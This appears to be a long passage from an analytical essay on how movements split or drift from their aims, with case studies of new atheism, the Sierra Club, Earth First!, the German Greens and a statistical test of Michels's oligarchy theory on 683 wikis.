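This method works well for finding out what each side thought the fight was about, but it is much weaker for finding out how many people were on each side or why the quieter ones left. People who blog and make videos tend to be the most committed and the most quarrelsome, while those who simply lost interest leave nothing to quote. The search figures measure public curiosity about new atheism, not membership. Because the study covers a single case, it also can't show how often movements follow this course.

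### From bestsellers to a rally

New atheism began with bestsellers criticising religion by Sam Harris in 2004, Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett in 2006, and Christopher Hitchens in 2007. Hostile critics coined the name, according to an article on E-International Relations. The books found readers worried about religious violence after the September 11 attacks, and about conservative Christians who wanted abortion limited and creationism taught in schools. Atheists also had a grievance of their own, since most Americans told pollsters they would not vote for an atheist for president.

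Those readers found one another on forums, blogs, Reddit and YouTube, where they could organise without a headquarters and start groups without anyone's approval. In 2007 the director of Dawkins's foundation started a campaign that urged atheists to "come out", an idea borrowed from the gay rights movement. The Secular Student Alliance supported 129 atheist groups on campuses in August 2009 and 328 in May 2012. About 25,000 people came to the Reason Rally in Washington that year.

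Activists argued about tactics throughout. PZ Myers, a biologist with a popular blog, thought that polite atheism had failed and wanted to ridicule religion. Paul Kurtz, who had founded several of the older secular organisations, called confrontation "a strategic blunder" because it put off possible allies. Some also had doubts about the name. Dennett suggested "Brights" instead of "atheists", and Harris wanted to drop the label altogether. The movement survived these disagreements, as most movements do.

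### Elevatorgate and Atheism Plus

The disagreement that split the movement began in 2011. Rebecca Watson, a blogger, said in a video that a man had propositioned her in a lift at four in the morning during an atheist conference in Ireland, and that this had made her uneasy. She received a great deal of misogynistic abuse. Some critics accused her of exaggerating to promote radical feminism, and Dawkins told her to grow a thicker skin. People called the affair "Elevatorgate".

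In 2012 another blogger, Jen McCreight, responded to the abuse by proposing Atheism Plus, which would combine atheism with campaigns against racism, sexism and homophobia. McCreight wanted atheists to be more than people "who happen to not believe in gods". Many bloggers welcomed the idea, including some who called themselves new atheists. One of them, Richard Carrier, went further and said the movement should disown anyone who attacked feminism or defended racism.

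Supporters of Atheism Plus had a reasonable case. Most of the movement's prominent figures were white men, and women said its conferences and forums were unwelcoming. Several well-known men faced allegations of sexual harassment. A movement that wanted to grow had to deal with these problems. Supporters also thought the wider causes followed from the original one, because much of the harm religion does falls on women and gay people. The writer Greta Christina asked why the people who had joined first should decide which issues were central.

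Their opponents had a reasonable case too. As the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci pointed out, atheism is a view about whether gods exist and doesn't commit anyone to a political programme. People had joined to criticise religion, and now other members were telling them to hold particular views on feminism or leave. Dawkins complained of "a climate of bullying". Jerry Coyne, a biologist and blogger, denied that the movement had a special problem with misogyny and called his progressive critics a pack of baying hounds.

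Kettell describes the second camp as typically conservative and libertarian. That fits some of its members but oversimplifies the politics of the best-known ones. *New Atheism finds new targets on the left* (Religion Watch, 2019), which summarizes an essay by Jacob Hamburger, notes that most of the new atheist leaders still insisted that they were good liberals and disapproved of Donald Trump. Many of them objected to one kind of left-wing politics rather than to the left in general.

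Over the next few years the two sides moved further apart. Myers came to think that new atheism had become a vehicle for racism and sexism. Some atheists on the other side decided that "wokeness" was now a bigger threat than religion. David Silverman, fired as president of American Atheists amid allegations of sexual harassment, later called for a "Secular Christianity" that would unite atheists and believers against the woke. Ayaan Hirsi Ali, once a leading critic of religion, announced in 2023 that she had become a Christian, partly because she thought atheism too weak and divisive to defend Western civilisation.

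A second Reason Rally in 2016 had a poor turnout, and most people judged it a failure. By 2017 the blogger Jack Vance, who had spent years arguing that atheists needed a movement, thought they no longer had one in any meaningful sense.

### The cause did better than the movement

Meanwhile, public opinion was becoming more favorable to atheists. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 18% of Americans said they would vote for a well-qualified atheist for president. That figure had reached 54% by June 2012, according to Winston, and 60% by 2020. The share of adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16% in 2007 to just under 20% in 2012, and reached a record 32% in 2022, according to Kettell.

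The gains have slowed since then. The share of Americans willing to vote for an atheist candidate was again 60% in Gallup's 2024 poll, according to the Center for Freethought Equality (2024), an advocacy group. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* reports that 28% of adults were religiously unaffiliated in the first half of 2026. The polling institute PRRI also found 28% in 2025 and says growth has levelled off. Gallup's series on the unaffiliated, which uses a different method, was still rising and reached a record 24% in 2025, according to Christian Today's *Religious ‘nones’ reach record high in US*.

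The movement probably can't take much credit for any of this. Gallup's series started at 2% in 1948, so Americans were leaving religion long before Dawkins wrote about it, and they kept leaving after the movement collapsed. A cause can do well or badly for reasons that have little to do with its campaigners, so its progress is a poor guide to whether they have kept to their aims.

### The empty signifier

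Kettell argues that the movement broke up because "atheism" was an empty signifier, a term so vague that each person who uses it can supply their own meaning. For example, suppose a hundred neighbours join a club called Friends of the Park. Some want flower beds, some want a football pitch, and some want to keep dogs out. The club grows quickly at first because nobody has to give anything up to join. Then it raises enough money for one project, and the members discover that they never agreed on what the club was for.

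Atheism is compatible with almost any politics, so socialists, libertarians and people who had just left a strict church could all join the movement and assume that the others were like them. This was an advantage while the main job was to show that atheists existed in large numbers. But once the movement had conferences to run and harassment complaints to deal with, people had to decide who should speak, how everyone should behave and whom to exclude. Their shared atheism did not help them decide. Each side could then sincerely believe that the other was subverting the movement's purpose, the belief that the psychologist Fabio Sani connects with splits.

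This also makes it very hard to say who drifted. To show that Atheism Plus was drift, a critic would need to compare it with a founding purpose, and the movement had never adopted one. The closest it had was a shared aim of making atheism respectable and winning equal treatment for atheists, which both sides could claim to serve. McCreight argued for the change in public and gave it a new name, so it looks more like an attempted revision than drift, though a large part of the movement rejected it. Silverman's alliance with Christians is harder to reconcile with any version of the original aim, but he argued for it openly too.

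Many movements with vague names have lasted, which is the weak point in Kettell's argument. Without a comparison between movements, it isn't clear how vague a label has to be before it causes trouble, or whether the atheist movement would have stayed united in a calmer decade.

At least one older case looks similar. Rectenwald, in *Mid-Nineteenth-Century Secularism as Modern Secularity* (2017), describes how British secularists fell out over what "Secularism" meant. George Holyoake, who founded the movement, wanted believers and unbelievers to work together on improving life in this world. Charles Bradlaugh, who took over most of it, thought Secularism logically amounted to atheism. In 1877 Bradlaugh and Annie Besant republished a banned pamphlet on birth control, and Holyoake and others left to found the British Secular Union. Historians have often blamed birth control for the split, but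 Rectenwald argues that the disagreement about the word went deeper and already existed in the early 1850s.

### Other explanations

Coyne has argued that new atheism faded because it succeeded in making unbelief respectable, which left people with less need of a movement. The polls give this some support, but atheists still came last in the 2012 poll, in which 54% of Americans would have voted for an atheist, 58% for a Muslim and 68% for a gay or lesbian candidate. Skeptic Ink's *Contra Coyne on New Atheism’s success* (2026) objects that religious influence on policy has grown in recent years and that atheist organisations became absorbed in culture-war disputes instead of fighting it. Atheists also spent years denouncing one another, which people who think they have won don't usually do. Success may still have helped cause the split, since atheists who felt less threatened from outside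 had less reason to put up with each other.

Others say that harassment and sexism drove people away. Vridar (2018) quotes a post in which Myers declares the movement dead for this reason. He adds that atheists who accept no principle beyond "there is no god" have no grounds, as atheists, for disowning people who behave badly. This is close to Kettell's argument, and explains why the movement handled harassment so poorly. Coyne responded to similar claims in *Is there an atheist "movement", and is it afflicted with toxic misogyny?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), arguing that they rested on anecdotes and that the atheists he met seemed less sexist than the general population. He was right about the anecdotes, but offered only his own impression in return. The abuse of Watson was real, and it is hard to believe that it drove nobody away, but nobody knows how many people left because of it.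 Finding out would have required a survey of those who left.

A third explanation is that the atheist movement split because American politics as a whole was splitting. Kettell accepts much of this. He cites polling in which the average gap between Republicans and Democrats on ten political values grew from 17.1 to 31.4 points in a decade. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people stayed as atheist as before, but that social justice took over the role new atheism had played in their lives. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *What Became of Atheism, Part One*, thinks the label became embarrassing among educated liberals, who quietly dropped it. Both accounts suggest that many people left without taking part in any quarrel, so a study based on what the quarrellers wrote would miss them.

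The dates leave the cause of the break-up uncertain. Elevatorgate and Atheism Plus came well before Trump ran for president, so his rise cannot have started the split, although it probably made it worse. Google searches for "new atheism" stayed high until early 2014, more than a year after Atheism Plus began. That could mean that the quarrel took time to damage the movement, or just that people were looking it up.

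The Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF), a membership organisation that mostly fights legal battles to keep church and state separate, is a more useful comparison. It had just over 20,000 members in 2016, when the wider movement was breaking up, and about 40,000 by the end of 2024. Its members lived through the same culture war, but they had joined an organisation with a definite job. The growth is what Kettell's theory would predict, but it also fits the theory that politics was to blame for the break-up, because FFRF's members hardly differ in their politics. In a survey reported in FFRF's *Year in Review* (2024), 94% of them planned to vote for Joe Biden. A group with a clear task and politically mixed members would better distinguish the two theories.

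### The organisations outlived the movement

Kettell compares the movement with a standard lifecycle in which movements emerge, come together, become bureaucratic and then decline. The atheist movement broke up without becoming bureaucratic, and it never had the entrenched officials Michels had warned about.

A few authors and bloggers with enormous audiences led the movement, though nobody had elected them and nobody could remove them. They did not depend on it for a living the way Social Democratic officials depended on their party. Dawkins would go on selling books whether or not atheists had a movement. Probably no one with influence, then, had a strong reason to keep the two sides together. Salaried officials might have made the movement duller and more cautious, but they would have had a strong reason to seek a compromise and some authority to impose one.

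The older formal organisations had already been through their own splits. Fazzino and Cragun (2017), in *"Splitters!"*, interviewed 15 of their past and present leaders. In 1978 Kurtz lost the editorship of the American Humanist Association's magazine in a dispute over who controlled its money, and then founded a rival council. That year Anne Nicol Gaylor of the Freedom From Religion Foundation also fell out with Madalyn Murray O'Hair, who ran American Atheists. These fights were much more about money, control and difficult personalities than about what atheism meant. O'Hair once returned a cheque that Kurtz's council had sent American Atheists for a magazine subscription, with an obscenity scrawled across it, and the bitterness between the groups lasted for decades.

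Relations between the groups improved after 2000, when new leaders took over and the groups had a common opponent in the religious right. Leaders from more than 22 groups met in 2005, and most of the large organisations then joined a shared lobbying body. Fazzino and Cragun conclude that the splits had made the movement stronger, because each group now appealed to a slightly different kind of supporter and a scandal in one would not bring down the rest.

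Fazzino and Cragun saw growing unity at about the time when Kettell sees collapse. Both accounts can be right, because Fazzino and Cragun talked to the heads of organisations, while Kettell read the bloggers. The heads had good reason to describe their relations as friendly, but they really were cooperating. Their organisations survived and got on better, while the looser movement around them fell apart. American Atheists could also fire its president and carry on, which the looser movement could not do.

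In 2024, however, the Freedom From Religion Foundation took American Atheists to court over a bequest the two groups shared with Planned Parenthood. American Atheists said it stood to lose as much as $300,000. According to its *Statement Regarding Resolution of FFRF Litigation*, the parties eventually settled and every beneficiary kept a share. Like the NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund, the two groups shared an aim and many donors, and they fell out over money.

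### The Freedom From Religion Foundation in 2024

The argument over Atheism Plus came up again at the end of 2024, this time inside a formal organisation. The foundation had published an article by Kat Grant, a former legal fellow, which concluded that "a woman is whoever she says she is". Coyne, a member of its honorary board, wrote a reply, which the foundation published and took down a day later. Coyne, Dawkins and the psychologist Steven Pinker resigned, and the foundation dissolved the 14-member honorary board.

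The two sides describe Coyne's article differently. In *I resign from the Freedom from Religion Foundation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024), Coyne says he was only defending a biological definition of sex. Religion News Service's *Freedom From Religion Foundation dissolves honorary board in spat over trans issues* reports that the article also argued that transgender women are more likely to be sexual predators than other women and should not work as rape counsellors. Freethought Blogs' *FFRF and Jerry Coyne* (2025) takes the foundation's side and says Coyne ignored confounding factors such as biased policing.

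Coyne accused the foundation of "mission creep" and said he and others had warned it three times about straying into politics. In *Freedom From Religion Foundation supports LGBTQIA-plus rights*, the foundation answers that defending these rights is an "indirect component" of its mission, because many attacks on them are attempts to write religious doctrine into law.

The foundation's history supports it on this point. Gaylor was an abortion-rights campaigner, and by most accounts she started the foundation because religion was getting in the way of women's reproductive rights. It had therefore fought religious influence on laws about sex and the body from the beginning, and opposing religiously motivated laws against transgender people is a fairly natural extension. Coyne's side has a better argument about the article itself. When the foundation set up the honorary board, it named its two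 purposes as promoting freethought and defending the constitutional ban on established religion. Whether a woman is whoever she says she is has no obvious bearing on the constitutional ban, and deleting a board member's reply seems inconsistent with promoting freethought. Gaylor's daughter, Annie Laurie Gaylor, who now runs the foundation with her husband, said that they should have turned the article down.

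The members seem to have mostly sided with the leaders. The foundation says that 97% of its members support civil rights for LGBTQ people. American Atheists joined 16 national secular groups in a statement making the same commitment, and reported that 82% of the 34,000 nonreligious Americans it had surveyed wanted such groups to prioritize LGBTQ equality. But Coyne also says he supports equal legal rights, so these figures don't quite show that members disagreed with him. Nobody seems to have asked members whether the foundation should have removed his article.

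Some readers of Coyne's blog said they were cancelling their memberships. But the honorary board had no power over the foundation, and its members had only lent their names, so the foundation could manage without them.

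## Splits and changes of aim in environmental groups

The Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, has a written purpose, which the atheist movement never had. John Muir and his friends founded the club in San Francisco in 1892 to explore, enjoy and "render accessible" the mountains of the Pacific coast, and to win support for preserving the forests of the Sierra Nevada. In 1951 the club changed "render accessible" to "preserve". Members elect the national board and the leaders of local groups, and they have several times used the national elections to fight over the club's purpose.

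### Brower and Friends of the Earth

David Brower became the Sierra Club's first executive director in 1952, when it had 7,000 members and a budget of $75,000. By 1969 membership had grown more than tenfold and the budget was nearly $3 million, according to Sports Illustrated's *Brower Power Awaits the Verdict* (1969). Brower's campaign against dams near the Grand Canyon had made the club famous, and the club had lost its tax exemption because of its lobbying.

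The dispute that ended Brower's career at the Sierra Club began when a Californian utility planned a nuclear plant on Nipomo Dunes, which the club wanted as a park. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) describes how the club's president, William Siri, a biophysicist who thought nuclear power safe, negotiated privately with the company. It agreed to leave the dunes alone if the club would endorse a site at Diablo Canyon instead. In May 1966 the board approved the deal by nine votes to one, after Siri and a local club leader, neither of whom had been inside the canyon, described it as a "treeless slot". Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, knew the canyon and said it contained the largest coast live oak on record. His photographs helped convince Brower that the vote was a mistake.

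The objectors forced the first referendum in the club's history. The board rewrote the question so that it opened with saving the dunes, and in April 1967 the members backed the board by 11,341 to 5,225. Brower's allies won a majority on the board the following year and reversed the endorsement. In 1969 Brower ran for the board, and his slate lost by three to one. He resigned that May and founded Friends of the Earth.

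Historians have usually called this a fight about methods, but Schrepfer argues that it was also about nuclear power, economic growth and whether ordinary unspoilt coast deserved protection as well as spectacular scenery. Voters, however, mostly heard Brower's opponents say that he overspent, ignored the board and campaigned against policies he was paid to carry out. In Schrepfer's view, the 1967 result had more to do with protecting the club's credibility than with reactors. A poll that Sports Illustrated reported in 1969 fits this reading. It found that 85% of members wanted the club to do more and do it faster, yet members then voted heavily against Brower, who was offering that.

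The biologist Paul Ehrlich said he would accept a 50-50 chance that Brower would destroy the club, because if the club worried mainly about its own survival, there would soon be no environment left for it to exist in. Michels had made much the same complaint about the Social Democrats, but he blamed paid officials for the caution. In the club, Brower was the paid official and the militant, and the caution came from elected volunteers, some of them among his oldest friends.

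This split probably helped the campaign against nuclear power. Friends of the Earth opposed reactors early on and later backed mass protests, while the Sierra Club kept lobbying and suing. The club turned against new reactors in 1974, after federal hearings had exposed untested safety systems and geologists had found a large fault near Diablo Canyon. It opposed the Diablo plant itself in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and by then the two groups were allies. Maynard Munger, an estate agent who stood for the board against Brower's slate, had described this division of labour in advance. He said that you send out a noisy rabble-rouser, then offer your friend in government a deal to make the noise stop. Friends of the Earth has since spread to 76 countries, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Foundation of "Friends of the Earth"*.

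The campaign's benefit to the environment is less clear. The plant opened in 1985 anyway, and many people who worry about climate change now think opposing reactors prolonged the burning of coal and gas. Brower himself had once recommended reactors as a way to save canyons from dams.

### The immigration votes

In the 1960s most environmentalists worried about population growth, and the Sierra Club co-published Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. From 1989 to 1996 the club supported greatly limiting immigration, according to its *Population Control and Immigration*. The board switched to neutrality in 1996, and opponents of the change collected enough signatures to put the question to a member vote.

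Opponents of the Sierra Club's neutrality on immigration said that Americans consume far more than their share of the world's resources, and that immigrants and their children accounted for more than half of the country's population growth. They thought it dishonest to campaign against overpopulation while ignoring immigration. Their supporters included the biologist E.O. Wilson and Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day. The club's leaders replied that moving people from one country to another does not change the world's population, and that blaming immigrants would drive away people the movement needed. The Los Angeles Times article *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration* reported that neutrality won by 60.1% to 39.2% in 1998, on a turnout of 15%. The same paper's *Political Shades of Green Clash* (2004) reported that about 1,000 members resigned.

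The losing side then tried to win control of the board, and by 2004 it was three seats short (The Washington Times, 2004). Its candidates that year included Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado, and Frank Morris, an active member of the NAACP. The rules made a takeover fairly easy. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue?* (2004), anyone who had paid $25 by the end of January could vote, and anyone with signatures from 360 members could run for the board. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, warned that white supremacists were urging their followers to join. The club's president, Larry Fahn, thought outside campaigns had probably brought in around 8,000 new members.

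After the publicity, nearly 23% of the members voted, compared with 8.7% the year before. Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* reports more than 100,000 votes for each of the leadership's candidates and just under 16,000 for the leading challenger. At that turnout, 8,000 recruits could not have changed the result. In a year like 2003, when only about 65,000 people voted, they would have cast more than a tenth of the votes. Greenpeace avoids this danger by letting only 66 people, each involved for at least six years, elect its board, which leaves its 200,000 other American supporters without a vote.

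Voters in 1998 and April 2004 did not know about David Gelbaum, an investor who had given the club more than $100 million and tried hard to stay anonymous. *The Man Behind the Land* (Weiss, 2004) made the gifts public that October. Gelbaum acknowledged that he had threatened to stop giving if the club took a stance against immigration, as OC Weekly also recounts. He dated the warning to 1994 or 1995, shortly before the board dropped its old policy.

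That looks like capture, and it may have contributed to the board's decision, but the members apparently wanted the same thing as the donor. They voted again in 2005, six months after the story came out, and rejected lower immigration limits by 102,455 to 19,898, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate*. A leader of the losing side said the club's leadership had outspent them by 20 to 1, though money alone seems unlikely to explain a margin of five to one.

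The dispute harmed the club somewhat and brought it little benefit. Fahn said it had distracted the club from its main goals all year. Some club members already belonged to organisations devoted to reducing immigration, so the dispute did not create a new division of labour.

### The wider agenda after 2017

In 2017 Michael Brune, then executive director of the Sierra Club, argued that the club could not defend the environment if it worked only on "environmental issues". Deseret News quotes his reasons, which were partly practical. Border walls stop wildlife as well as people, for example, and he thought the economic policies that let companies cut wages also led them to dump mine waste in streams. The club had worked on pollution in poor neighbourhoods since the 1990s, and in 2013 the board had dropped its neutrality on immigration and endorsed a path to citizenship. The club went much further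 after 2017, calling in 2020 for slavery reparations and defunding the police.

Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) reported in the New York Times article *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. It had laid off staff three times since 2022 to deal with a projected $40 million deficit. It had also fired its executive director, Ben Jealous, who said the decision was racially motivated.

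The 60% figure overstates the loss, because the four million included people who had only signed a petition. The number of dues-paying members fell by 27% from the start of 2021, according to passages quoted in *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. That is still a serious loss. The club says it cut back on recruiting casual supporters in 2023, but most of the decline had already happened by then.

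The Sierra Club's accounts look better than the headlines. Its revenue was $167.5 million in 2022, according to Intellispect, and $169 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Sierra Club*, a fall of about 6% after inflation. Its net assets rose from $81.5 million in 2019 to $111.3 million in 2024, according to Siviq's figures from the club's tax filings. The club's charitable arm did worse. The Sierra Club Foundation's *2021 Financials* (2022) gives revenue of $118.5 million, and ProPublica lists $89.1 million for 2023, when the foundation spent $113 million. Some of the club's steady income may therefore have come from the foundation's reserves.

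The best evidence that the agenda drove people away is a late-2020 survey of dues-paying members, which the Times obtained. Members ranked climate change as their top priority, and racism tied for last. More than half worried that the shift would "detract from its core mission of protecting the environment". The leaders had these results before much of the decline and continued with the agenda. But the survey can't show how many of the worried members left.

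Overspending probably explains more of the layoffs. Donors gave heavily to the club during Donald Trump's first term, and its labour costs doubled between 2016 and 2024. A group that hires during a temporary surge in donations will have to cut staff when the surge ends, whatever they were working on. The surge also raised the 2019 numbers, so measuring from that year makes the later decline look larger. The numbers peaked that year, two years after Brune announced the wider agenda.

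One often-repeated figure comes from Jim Dougherty, a director, who complained that the 2019 budget assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time staff to "national equity investment" and two to defending the Arctic refuge from drilling. Most of the 108 were existing employees whose duties had changed, so they account for little of the extra cost, but their new duties do show where the club was putting its effort. Dougherty said no other director agreed with him.

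Total income after 2020 is a poor guide for comparing the Sierra Club with other green groups, because a large gift can hide years of losses in small donors. In November 2020 Jeff Bezos's climate fund gave $100 million each to five large organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, but nothing to the club. The climate campaign 350.org cut staff and suspended its American programmes in late 2025 after its income fell by about a quarter, which suggests that the club's troubles were not unique. But 350.org also ties climate to social justice, so its decline could fit either explanation. A fair test would compare small donors at groups that broadened their agendas with those at groups that did not.

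The leaders stand by the shift. The club replied that the Times article "couldn't be more wrong" and that its mission was still clean air, clean water, affordable clean energy and public lands. Critics have also attacked the club from the opposite direction. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Pedro da Silva, a former director at the foundation, alleges that racism inside the organisation hinders its mission.

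Legal Planet blames staff who were younger and further left than the club's founders and funders, and who pushed one another towards stronger positions. This is close to Jenkins's account of the National Council of Churches, where prosperity and passive members gave a radical staff room to act. But the club's elected board approved the budgets, so the staff can't have acted alone. On this evidence, the wider agenda probably drove some members away and made a spending crisis harder to recover from, but nobody can say how many left because of it.

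### Earth First! and the loggers

In 1990 Earth First! had a similar argument about wilderness and social justice, which had begun as an argument about tactics. Dave Foreman, a former lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, founded the group with friends in 1980 because they thought the big organisations compromised too much. Its members blockaded logging roads and damaged machinery, and some hammered metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw. In 1987 a saw blade hit a spike at a mill in Cloverdale, California, and badly injured a worker, though nobody showed that Earth First! was responsible.

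Judi Bari, a carpenter and former union organiser, wanted loggers as allies against the timber companies. In 1990 she and other activists in northern California renounced tree-spiking. Foreman left the same year, complaining that the group had moved to the left. In *Earth First!* (1995), the political scientist Martha Lee traces the split to what each side expected of people. Foreman's wing thought industrial society would collapse and wanted to save as much wild land as possible before it did. Bari's wing thought people could learn to live differently, so only that wing saw sense in having loggers as allies.

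After the split, Bari's side held a summer of mass protest in the redwoods, and Foreman helped start the Wildlands Project, which designed networks of connected nature reserves. A single group could hardly have done both well, since a campaign can't win loggers' support while it includes people who spike trees. The split may still have weakened Earth First!, but the FBI's arrest of Foreman in 1989 and the car bomb that nearly killed Bari in May 1990 also hurt it. Foreman later served on the Sierra Club's board and backed the 1998 proposal to limit immigration.

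### The German Greens enter government

The German Greens had to decide whether to share power. They founded their party in 1980 on four principles (ecology, social justice, grass-roots democracy and non-violence) and won seats in the national parliament in 1983. Petra Kelly, one of the founders, called it an "anti-party party". At first the party made its members of parliament give up their seats halfway through the term, so that nobody could become a career politician.

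The realists in the West German Greens, led by Joschka Fischer, wanted coalitions with the Social Democrats because ministers can change laws. The fundamentalists, including Jutta Ditfurth, thought that as a junior partner the party would end up defending policies it had been founded to oppose, and that its strength lay in the protest movements outside parliament. Fischer became environment minister in the state of Hesse in 1985, and just over a year later the coalition collapsed in a dispute over a plutonium plant, which each side could cite as evidence for its view.

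In 1990, after years of public feuding, the West German Greens fell just short of the 5% of the vote they needed to stay in parliament. This was partly because of the feud and partly because they had campaigned on the climate while most voters were thinking about German reunification. Leading fundamentalists left the party in 1990 and 1991. One of them, Ditfurth, founded a rival group that stayed tiny. The Greens returned to parliament in 1994 and entered the national government in 1998.

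In office the Greens passed a law that guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, which helped to make solar power cheap worldwide. They also negotiated a gradual end to nuclear power, though the fundamentalists had demanded an immediate one. Fischer, now foreign minister, supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Germany's first combat mission since 1945. At a special conference that May, a protester threw a bag of red paint at Fischer and burst his eardrum, and the delegates then voted to back Fischer. The fundamentalists had predicted compromises of this kind. But the realists got the laws they had gone into government for, and anti-nuclear groups outside the party went on blocking trains of radioactive waste. The party and the street movement divided the work between them, and the faction that left the party contributed little to either.

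### How American environmentalism became partisan

American environmentalists had no party of their own with a chance of entering government and came to depend on the Democrats. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that environmentalism divides Americans more than most other issues do, and more than it divides people in other countries. Voters of both parties supported environmental protection in the 1980s.

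Jeffrey Heninger's explanation, summarised in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, emphasises the choices of particular people. In the 1980s and early 1990s, environmentalists and climate scientists worked closely with Democrats such as Al Gore but did not build ties with Republicans who would still have listened. They and their allies then backed proposals that were easy to attack. A 1993 energy tax exempted favoured industries and did not target greenhouse gases. The 1997 Kyoto climate treaty had no chance in the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against its main terms. These defeats gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change, so environmentalists might still have found allies at the others.

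Heninger blames the companies and the conservative think tanks more than the environmentalists, but focuses on the environmentalists because other activists can learn from their choices. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger recommends working with both parties and avoiding opinions on unrelated issues. The advice is partly for AI safety campaigners, some of whom want to copy the climate movement. Heninger also warns against relying too heavily on one case.

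*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* finds critical flaws in this account and says it would not deserve a place at an academic conference. The main difficulty is that nobody can know whether Republicans would have stayed friendly if environmentalists had behaved more carefully. Oil and coal companies stood to lose enormous sums from any effective climate law, and many Republicans already disliked regulation, so the companies might well have found allies anyway. A movement can lose half its audience because its opponents worked hard to turn people against it, even if it has not drifted from its aims.

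The dates also make it unlikely that the Sierra Club's wider agenda started the partisan split. The parties were already moving apart in the 1990s, when the club was trying to stay out of the immigration debate. It didn't endorse a path to citizenship until 2013, and it took up many other progressive causes after 2017. It seems more likely that partisanship came first and made the wider agenda feel natural, because by then most of the people a green group dealt with were on the same side about everything else.

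### Which of these changes were drift

The table applies the four questions to the main changes.

| Change | End or means? | Did the reasons come first? | Who gained? | Would original supporters accept it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club endorses Diablo Canyon, 1966 | Means | Only to the board, after private talks | The utility, and the dunes | Two-thirds of voters did, on a reworded question | Badly handled compromise |
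| Sierra Club turns against nuclear power, 1974–79 | Means | Yes, after hearings and the discovery of a fault | Nobody obvious | Members agreed by 69% to 27% in a survey | Revision |
| Sierra Club drops immigration limits, 1996 | Means | Partly, since the donor's threat was secret | The club kept its largest known donor | Yes, in 1998 and again in 2005 | Revision, with a doubt about motive |
| Sierra Club widens its agenda, from 2017 | Partly the end | Yes, but leaders resisted debate | Staff and allied causes | More than half worried about it | Part revision, part drift |
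| Earth First! renounces tree-spiking, 1990 | Means for Bari, the end for Foreman | Yes | Loggers, who were safer | Foreman did not | Revision that led to a schism |
| German Greens join governments, from 1985 | Means | Yes, over years of open argument | Leaders who became ministers | Most stayed, and leading fundamentalists left | Revision |
| German Greens back the 1999 bombing | The end, since non-violence was a founding principle | Partly, since delegates voted after it began | Fischer and the coalition | A majority of delegates did | Contested revision |

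The club's wider agenda is the hardest to judge. The club had argued for decades that clean air matters to the health of people who live beside refineries, and someone who joined to protect nature could follow that argument, so the work on pollution in poor neighbourhoods was revision. The link from clean air or public lands to defunding the police is much harder to see, and causes with no clear link to the environment were drift. Brune published his reasons for the wider agenda in 2017. But when Aaron Mair, the club's first Black board president, wrote a defence of Muir against Brune's criticism of the founder's racism, the club refused to publish it, and censured him after he published it elsewhere. The club's leaders already knew that more than half of their members were worried, so they needed to have that argument in the open.

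The 2013 decision on immigration is a smaller example. The members had voted for neutrality in 1998 and 2005, but the board gave it up by supporting a path to citizenship. The directors could argue that they had not broken the earlier decision, because a path to citizenship is a different question from the number of immigrants. Still, the members had voted to stay out of the subject, and another vote would have been the safest way to find out whether they had changed their minds.

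## Comparative studies: when organisations resist rule by a few

A few researchers have compared many organisations, or two that started out much alike, to find what protects an organisation from rule by a few. Most studied unions or websites, and most measured who held power, not whether the organisation kept to its purpose.

### A test on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's theory on wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit. The company Wikia hosted the wikis, which cover subjects such as video games, television series and the city of Seattle. Its records include every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1% and discarded those with corrupt data, which left 683. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators, who can delete pages and block users.

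Wikis are a hard test for Michels because some of the pressures he described are missing. The administrators are volunteers with no salaries to protect, and a wiki can appoint as many as it likes at no cost. The three hypotheses were:

1. As a wiki gains contributors, it becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator.
2. As a wiki gains contributors, administrators make more edits to the pages where people discuss and write its rules, for a given total of edits to those pages.
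3. As a wiki gains contributors, administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors, for a given total of edits by such people.

Shaw and Hill fitted a model for each hypothesis, using up to 146,858 observations of one wiki in one week. The models give each wiki its own starting level and hold constant its age, its pages, its administrators and how busy it was that week. In outline, the model for appointments is

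log-odds of a new administrator = −0.210 × ln(accounts) + the other factors,

where *accounts* is the number of registered users who have ever edited the wiki. One log-unit of growth means multiplying the accounts by about 2.7. The odds of an appointment are then e^(−0.210), or 0.81, times as high. Wikis appointed someone in only 2% of weeks, so a wiki that would have made appointments in 20 weeks out of 1,000 would make them in about 16 after growing that much, if nothing else changed.

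The other two hypotheses also held, but the effects are tiny. When accounts double, administrators make about 1.7% more edits to the rule-making pages and undo about 3.2% more edits by experienced contributors. (Shaw and Hill write that a 1% rise in accounts brings increases of 3% and 5%, but this misstates their coefficients, which are 0.025 and 0.045.) Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the increases amount to fractions of an edit per week and that members might not feel a stark shift into oligarchy. A further check supports the direction of the findings: as wikis grew, fewer people took part in rule-making, among both administrators and other members.

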